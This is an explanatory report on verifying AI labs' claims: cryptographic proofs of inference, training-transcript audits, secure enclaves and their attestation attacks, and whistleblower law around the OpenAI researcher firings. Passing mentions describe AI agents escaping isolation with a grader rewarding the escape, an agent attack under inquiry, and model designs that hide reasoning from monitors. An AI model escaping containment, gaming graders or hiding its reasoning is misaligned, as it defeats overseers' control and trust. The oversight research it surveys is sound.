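*AViD Workshop 2026* (May 2026), a summary of a research meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, noted that such cryptographic proofs had historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that researchers had been closing the gap over the previous two years.

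In early November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, which Anthropic calls provable inference. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token. The main figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

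The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads the 6.5 MB commitment, then receives a proof of about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor. One H100, a chip commonly used to run AI models, can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as processing the same text without proofs, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

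A lab is unlikely to accept that overhead for every reply, but proving one randomly chosen reply in 1,000 would take only about 7% more chip time on the same measure. That would be practical for an evaluator checking a lab, or for a lab worried that an intruder has tampered with its model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system from MoonMath.ai. On one chip, Sable can prove a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. However, they are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all. Sable is therefore suitable for open-weight models, but a lab with secret weights could use it only sparingly.

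### What the proofs leave open

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations by an integer version of a model, which behaves slightly differently from the original that labs normally run. The proofs need exact whole numbers, but ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, so even the order of additions can affect the result.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original disagree about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the two had a 93% chance of agreeing on each token, they would agree on every token of a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 tries. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A failed check of an ordinary reply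 therefore doesn't show that the provider swapped the model.

A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to customers, but that version may be worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the original, compared with 0.7% for a common 8-bit format. The loss in practical tasks may be smaller. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

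FlashProve also has a looser check that accepts some deviations from the model's first choice. What the check proves depends on how much deviation it allows, so customers would need to know the limits.

Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have solved the problem by proving that ordinary floating-point calculations are correct within set rounding limits. Song reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks across five models. This is good evidence that the system accepts calculations done honestly, but whether it rejects falsified ones depends on mathematical proofs that are only weeks old.

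By default, FlashProve checks one token per request. It can check a whole reply, but it doesn't verify random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose among likely tokens. It also accepts a shortened reply, so a provider could cut off the end. Sable covers both sampling and the point where the reply stops.

Anthropic warns that its paper, the formally verified protocol and the code may not match exactly. An error in the verifier could let a false proof pass, and an error in the prover could leak part of the weights. A lab would want outside experts to examine the verifier and prover before relying on them.

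To use FlashProve, labs would have to publish a fingerprint of each model. Customers would also need to get the fingerprint from someone they trust, as Ticong points out, because a dishonest provider could supply the fingerprint of a cheaper model. An evaluator could be that trusted source by demanding proofs for a random sample of the answers to its test and publishing the fingerprint beside the score. Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*.

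ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require proof that a company serves only approved models. But a proof for one reply covers only that reply. The regulator would need a complete record of the company's traffic and would have to choose which replies to check itself.

Some methods need less computation but offer weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in its tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker needs the model, so an evaluator on the lab's premises could use it but customers of a closed lab couldn't. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the calculation and reveals only randomly chosen parts. This takes milliseconds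 instead of minutes, but a cheater is more likely to escape detection.

### Checking how a lab trained a model

An overseer may also want to know how much computing a training run used, or whether the data included research on dangerous viruses. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's claims about both in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. AI chips would regularly record hashes of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a training transcript consisting of the data, the code and copies of the model saved during the run.

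Inspectors would collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run each hash came from. The inspectors could then re-run parts of the transcript to check whether the listed data and code turned one saved copy of the model into the next. Shavit proposed this design but did not demonstrate it on a model.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests for such transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, also from 2023. The tests rely on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If a transcript lists data that the lab didn't use, the copy of the model saved just after the supposed training won't do unusually well on that data.

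Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and their tests caught every attack described in earlier research on training transcripts. The tests might still miss a new attack. A few secretly added documents would presumably be much harder to detect than a large false dataset.

Re-running an entire training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would check random segments. Suppose a transcript has *n* segments, *m* of them false, and the inspectors re-run *k*. Each random choice misses the false segments with a probability of 1 − *m*/*n*. The chance that at least one check finds a false segment is therefore about

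1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*.

If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. That chance hardly depends on the length of the transcript. With 10,000 segments, the inspectors would repeat only 3% of the training. For a run that cost $1 billion, that would come to about $30 million, which a government could pay but most nonprofits couldn't.

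Sampling is much less effective against rare cheating. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A lab could put all its dangerous virology papers into a single segment, and if that were the only false one in 10,000, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

Naci, who has proposed a system for monitoring AI computing, argues that a secret cheater is much easier to defend against because random sampling has to catch it only once. This is true of a lab that cheats often and would lose a great deal if anyone found out, but sampling helps little if cheating once is enough.

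The formula also assumes that the lab commits to the transcript before the inspectors choose the segments, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because even an honest segment may give a different result on different hardware. Suppose a computer rounds every result to four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and these differences can grow over many training steps, so a cheater could blame a discrepancy on the hardware.

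Srivastava and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer trains at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and records which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor can then repeat the training with the same rounding decisions. Using three types of Nvidia chip, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor still has to see the data, the code and the weights, so a lab would need to trust the auditor with some of its most valuable secrets.

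A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid that. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proves that a developer correctly carried out each training step on a committed dataset. It handled an image model with 10 million parameters, but each step took 15 minutes to prove, even with only 16 examples per step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

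*zkLLMPoT* (2026) adapts the idea to language models, including the architectures of Llama and Qwen2.5. Its protocol certifies how a committed copy of a model performs on an evaluation the auditor chooses. This is useful, but narrower than proving that the lab used only the data it listed.

| System | What it checks | Language or image model tested | Cost | Who sees the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
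| South and colleagues | Answers to test questions | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Nobody, but the general architecture leaks |
| FlashProve | Replies | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times ordinary processing | Nobody |
| Sable | Replies | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times ordinary processing | Proofs gradually leak the weights |
| Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud | Training data | 124 million | Re-running part of the training | The inspector |
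| Srivastava and colleagues | Training steps, by repeating them | 117 million | Re-running whatever the auditor checks | The auditor |
| Kaizen | Training steps, by proof | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | Nobody |

Cryptographic proofs of individual replies now work for models the size of large commercial ones, but methods for checking training have been demonstrated only on models thousands of times smaller. Until those methods work at frontier scale, an overseer who wants to know what a frontier lab trained on will have to look at the lab's records.

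### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave avoids most of the extra computation a proof requires by running the model normally on protected hardware. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of a program they have reviewed. This procedure is called attestation.

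*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by researchers including Christoph Schnabl, uses enclaves to run safety tests in which neither the lab nor the auditor has to trust the other. They agree on a program that will load the model, run the test and release only the score. Each checks the enclave's attestation before sending its encrypted files. The enclave then signs the score together with the hashes of the program, the model and the test. The paper includes a prototype that ran common safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

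OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a similar approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic acted as the model's owner, and the institute supplied the evaluation. Both reviewed and approved the code before it ran. The pilot showed that the two organizations could agree on a procedure and carry it out, but it used a small public model and harmless test data as stand-ins. It left open whether Anthropic would put its most valuable weights into an enclave, and whether the institute would do the same with a classified test.

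This works only if the manufacturer designed the chip properly and kept its signing keys safe, and nobody has tampered with the machine. The agreed program also must not leak confidential information through its output. For example, a program that returned the model's full answers could reveal many of the questions, and one that accepted unlimited questions could help an auditor copy the model.

That last condition is a serious weakness. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that Intel and AMD systems use for attestation. They could then forge convincing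 attestations for unprotected machines, including ones that relied on Nvidia's protected AI chips. Intel and AMD generally don't promise protection against attackers with physical access.

A lab that owns the server has physical access to it, so an evaluator who sends secret questions to an enclave in the lab's data center is trusting the lab not to attack its own hardware. The lab and the evaluator could put the server in a third party's building, with cameras and a tamper-evident case, but then the lab would have to trust the third party. An enclave is still useful there, because a dishonest employee would have to physically attack the server instead of copying a file.

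Another obstacle is the size of the most powerful models. Their weights take up several terabytes of memory, and current enclaves are typically unsuitable for running them at a large scale, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Enclaves will probably improve because labs have commercial reasons to want better ones. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, presents research on using enclaves to protect its model weights and its users' data.

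### How arms inspectors protect secrets

Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. To verify that a country is dismantling nuclear warheads, they have to confirm that the warheads are real without learning how to build one. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on equipment with an information barrier. Detectors would measure the plutonium inside a closed container, and a computer would compare the results with agreed thresholds and show inspectors only a green or red light.

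An enclave that releases only a test score works much like warhead inspection equipment that shows only a pass or fail light, and it creates the same mutual suspicion. The warhead's owner worries that the equipment records too much, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the light. Both have to examine the device before the measurement, and neither can be left alone with it afterward. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed prototypes of this equipment but never put it into regular use.

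In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method closer to a zero-knowledge proof. The owner preloads detectors with the complement of the pattern that a real warhead would produce when neutrons pass through it. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on which warhead. A real warhead fills every part of the detector to the same level, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The owner can't cheat by loading false patterns because it doesn't know which detectors the inspector will use on a warhead already known to be real.

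Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a less technical example. One country can request a surprise inspection of a site in another, and the inspected country may use "managed access" to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to test samples only for banned chemicals, or limit how many rooms they enter while letting them choose which ones. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

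This last rule would be useful at an AI lab, because under an ordinary contract the lab can just refuse access. If Anthropic wouldn't let METR see a model's architecture, for example, the rule would require it to show in some other way that the model's reasoning was still readable. Anthropic might let METR run tests on the model's internal state, or have a second evaluator inspect the design and answer an agreed question.

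The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention has limits. Chemical plants are large and hard to move, while someone can copy a model to another data center in hours. The convention is also a binding treaty, yet no country requested a surprise inspection in its first 25 years.

### What a valid proof can miss

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed most of its secret weapons program, some of it in buildings at a site they were already inspecting. The agency later asked countries for wider powers to look for undeclared activity. A lab could similarly provide a perfect transcript of one training run while conducting another on chips inspectors didn't know about.

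Cryptography can't find undeclared chips, so an overseer would need records of chip sales, visits to data centers or measurements from outside. The workshop summary describes sensors that measure a data center's power use to indicate whether it is training a model or answering users. They give only a rough picture but reveal few trade secrets. Mauricio Baker of RAND has suggested making a data center prove what its memory contains, or that it has erased the memory. The aim is to leave little room for an undeclared job, but inspectors would still have to know that the data center existed.

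A valid proof can also confirm the result of a bad test, such as the 50-question quiz in the earlier example. A lab might run 20 tests and publish a proof only for the most flattering result. The lab could rule this out by committing to the list of tests beforehand and publishing every result.

A proven score also doesn't show that customers are using the model that was tested. Retraining the model even slightly changes the hash of its weights, but customers will notice only if their own replies come with proofs. Even the same weights can behave very differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards. A lab could include its standing instructions and safety filters in the commitment, and issue a new commitment whenever it changed them. Someone would then have to decide which changes were large enough to require a new test.

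## Employees, confidentiality agreements and whistleblower law

A lab's staff may know about things that no proof or document covers, such as a training run on undeclared chips or 19 unflattering tests the lab left out of its report. They can also tell when a claim of secrecy is a pretext. In the earlier example of a redacted passage about tampering, whoever wrote the passage would know that only a tool's name was secret, which readers couldn't know.

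Employees can be mistaken or resentful, and most see only part of the company, so an evaluator has to check what they say against the company's records. But without their help, the evaluator may not know which records to ask for.

### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

Technology companies normally require employees to sign an agreement not to disclose confidential information during or after their employment. Such an agreement can cover much more than trade secrets. For example, the result of a failed safety test may be confidential even if it is worthless to a rival, and a lab can fire or sue an employee who reveals it.

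The law limits confidentiality agreements mainly when employees want to talk to the authorities. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars companies from using them to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. An employee could therefore tell the SEC that a lab had misled investors about its safety record, but this rule doesn't cover telling an evaluator or a newspaper.

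A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if the critic reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI wanted Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, to sign a lifelong one. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its agreements.

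### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). Whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned the employees didn't involve breaking the law.

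The signatories wanted labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Employees would use this channel first once it existed, but the signatories wanted them to be free to take their concerns to the public until then.

The letter was less clear about trade secrets. It asked labs to let employees raise concerns openly as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets, but also not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Both requests make sense for a failed safety test that wouldn't help a rival. They conflict if the danger is itself a trade secret, such as a new design that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. Employees could sensibly take such a secret to the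 independent organization, but labs would first have to agree to this.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. It added that unauthorized disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements shortly before the letter, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither company gave employees a general right to take confidential information to an independent organization or, as a last resort, to the public.

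### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects some whistleblowers from trade secret claims. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (*Exceptions to prohibitions*, 2018), a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

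Suppose an engineer learns that her lab told customers its agents ran in isolation when it knew some had escaped. She could give the Federal Trade Commission the agents' logs and the code of the grader that had rewarded the escape, but the immunity wouldn't cover her if she gave the same files to a journalist, or to METR for one of its reports. The statute does allow a person to reach an official "indirectly", so she could perhaps have an evaluator pass the files to the Commission.

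The immunity has other gaps. It applies only to trade secret law, so it doesn't stop the lab from firing her, and its wording doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. It also doesn't excuse opening files without authorization, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves this out can still sue the employee, but can't recover extra damages or its lawyers' fees.

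The requirement that an employee suspect a violation matters most for AI, because building a model whose reasoning nobody can read is legal. But AI safety laws are giving employees more violations to report. For instance, an employee who thinks her lab has broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements could disclose the relevant secrets to a state official.

### Protection from retaliation in California and the EU

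SB 53 also bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees or silencing them by contract. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to evaluators or journalists.

The employee must reasonably believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the first condition because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The second condition makes this less of a problem, because an employee can report that her lab never published a required safety document and doesn't have to predict a disaster.

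A bigger limitation is that these provisions cover only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while building a chatbot feature might not qualify, and a contractor wouldn't. California's general whistleblower law may help the engineer, but only if she reports a violation of law.

If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

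In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report a breach inside the company or to a competent authority. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports.

In limited cases, the directive also protects people who go public, including through a journalist. One is when an authority has received a report and taken no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. Another is when the whistleblower has good reason to believe that the breach could pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

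Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee who privately tells an outside evaluator such as METR about wrongdoing has normally made neither an official report nor a public disclosure. But the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel, so a lab could appoint METR. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer dismissed in San Francisco, because an American court would probably apply American law.

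### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to be illegal or catastrophic.

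Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with the authority to act. The bill doesn't list private evaluators or journalists as recipients. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, so a researcher who earned $500,000 a year and spent two years out of work would receive $2 million plus interest. No contract could waive these rights.

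The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and contains no trade secret immunity of its own. The existing immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so a lab might sue a researcher for revealing a trade secret if she told a Senate committee about a legal but dangerous model design. The lab might also argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill therefore didn't protect her job. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to the dangers the bill covers.

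| | Trade secret immunity | California SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Trade secret claims | Retaliation | Retaliation and liability | Retaliation |
| What a person can report | Suspected violations of law | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, specific dangers, weak security |
| Officials who may receive it | Federal, state and local | State attorney general, federal authorities | Competent authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
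| Private evaluator | No, except perhaps as a go-between | No | Only if the lab appoints it to receive reports | No |
| Journalist | No | No | In limited cases | No |

The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Common Dreams' *'Not in the US Interest'*, the House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions of the defense bill in November, so it remained uncertain whether the amendment would become law.

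If Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

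Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. He had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, to help analyze the logs. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

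Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to adopt designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for this, and in August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

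OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In its October 9 statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It later told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the firings.

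The fired OpenAI researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

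Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In her account, quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the access itself wasn't a problem, which makes the reason for her dismissal harder to understand.

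The public doesn't know who The Information's source was or what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three researchers deny being the source. OpenAI's statement gave no more specific reason for the firings (Associated Press, 2026), and the company says it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a justified dismissal from retaliation. The disappearing messages make this harder, because they may have contained evidence of a leak or evidence that there was none.

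Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the researchers' conversations with METR or Greenblatt, but both would protect certain warnings to managers. If Korbak could show that his internal warnings met SB 53's conditions and contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

In an open letter on October 8, the researchers urged OpenAI not to use their dismissals as an excuse to abandon its partnerships with outside evaluators. OpenAI did not abandon these partnerships, and in November it announced an agreement with METR, which has also hired Greenblatt. The researchers also feared that former colleagues would stop speaking freely. Korbak said some had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

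### An appointed contact without clear rules

OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear may be true of leaks to journalists, but it is less convincing for an employee whose job was to help outside investigators. Korbak had to decide what METR needed to know to understand the logs, and explaining how the agents worked could easily have involved a trade secret. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still developing its procedures during the inquiry.

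An employee in this position can get into trouble for saying too much but probably not for saying too little, so the safest choice is to answer only the exact question, even if the evaluator has overlooked something important.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

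### Possible rules

A written list of what employees may share would help, but they would have to stay silent about anything nobody had thought to include. Anthropic instead lets its staff share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, such as model architectures. This approach is better for finding unexpected problems, but the exclusion of architectures covers the subject Balesni was worried about. A lab could let staff say that a planned design would make a model harder to monitor without letting them describe the design.

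An approved channel would prevent disputes over the use of apps like Signal. If the lab and the evaluator both kept a record of the messages, an employee accused of leaking could show what she had written. But she would be less willing to criticize her manager there, because the lab could read her messages.

Evaluators need private interviews with employees, which METR has asked labs to allow. OpenAI requires Apollo to report approaches from employees outside an approved list. This rule probably makes leaks less likely, but it also discourages contact from the employees most likely to know about something OpenAI would rather hide. Evaluators could instead choose 30 employees to interview, partly at random, and never tell the lab who said what. The lab could still guess the source of a fact that only two people knew.

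These rules would do little to help an employee if the lab could fire her and refuse to explain why. In its contract with an evaluator, a lab could promise not to punish staff for answering in good faith within the agreed rules. If it later dismissed someone who had worked with the evaluator, it could give her written reasons and let an independent person examine the evidence in confidence and decide whether a leak had occurred, so that the secret would not have to be published.

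Legislators could also let evaluators receive protected reports. They would have to define "evaluator" narrowly, or a competitor could set one up to collect trade secrets from unhappy employees. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organizations would be a natural choice, because the bill already lets them interview a lab's staff.
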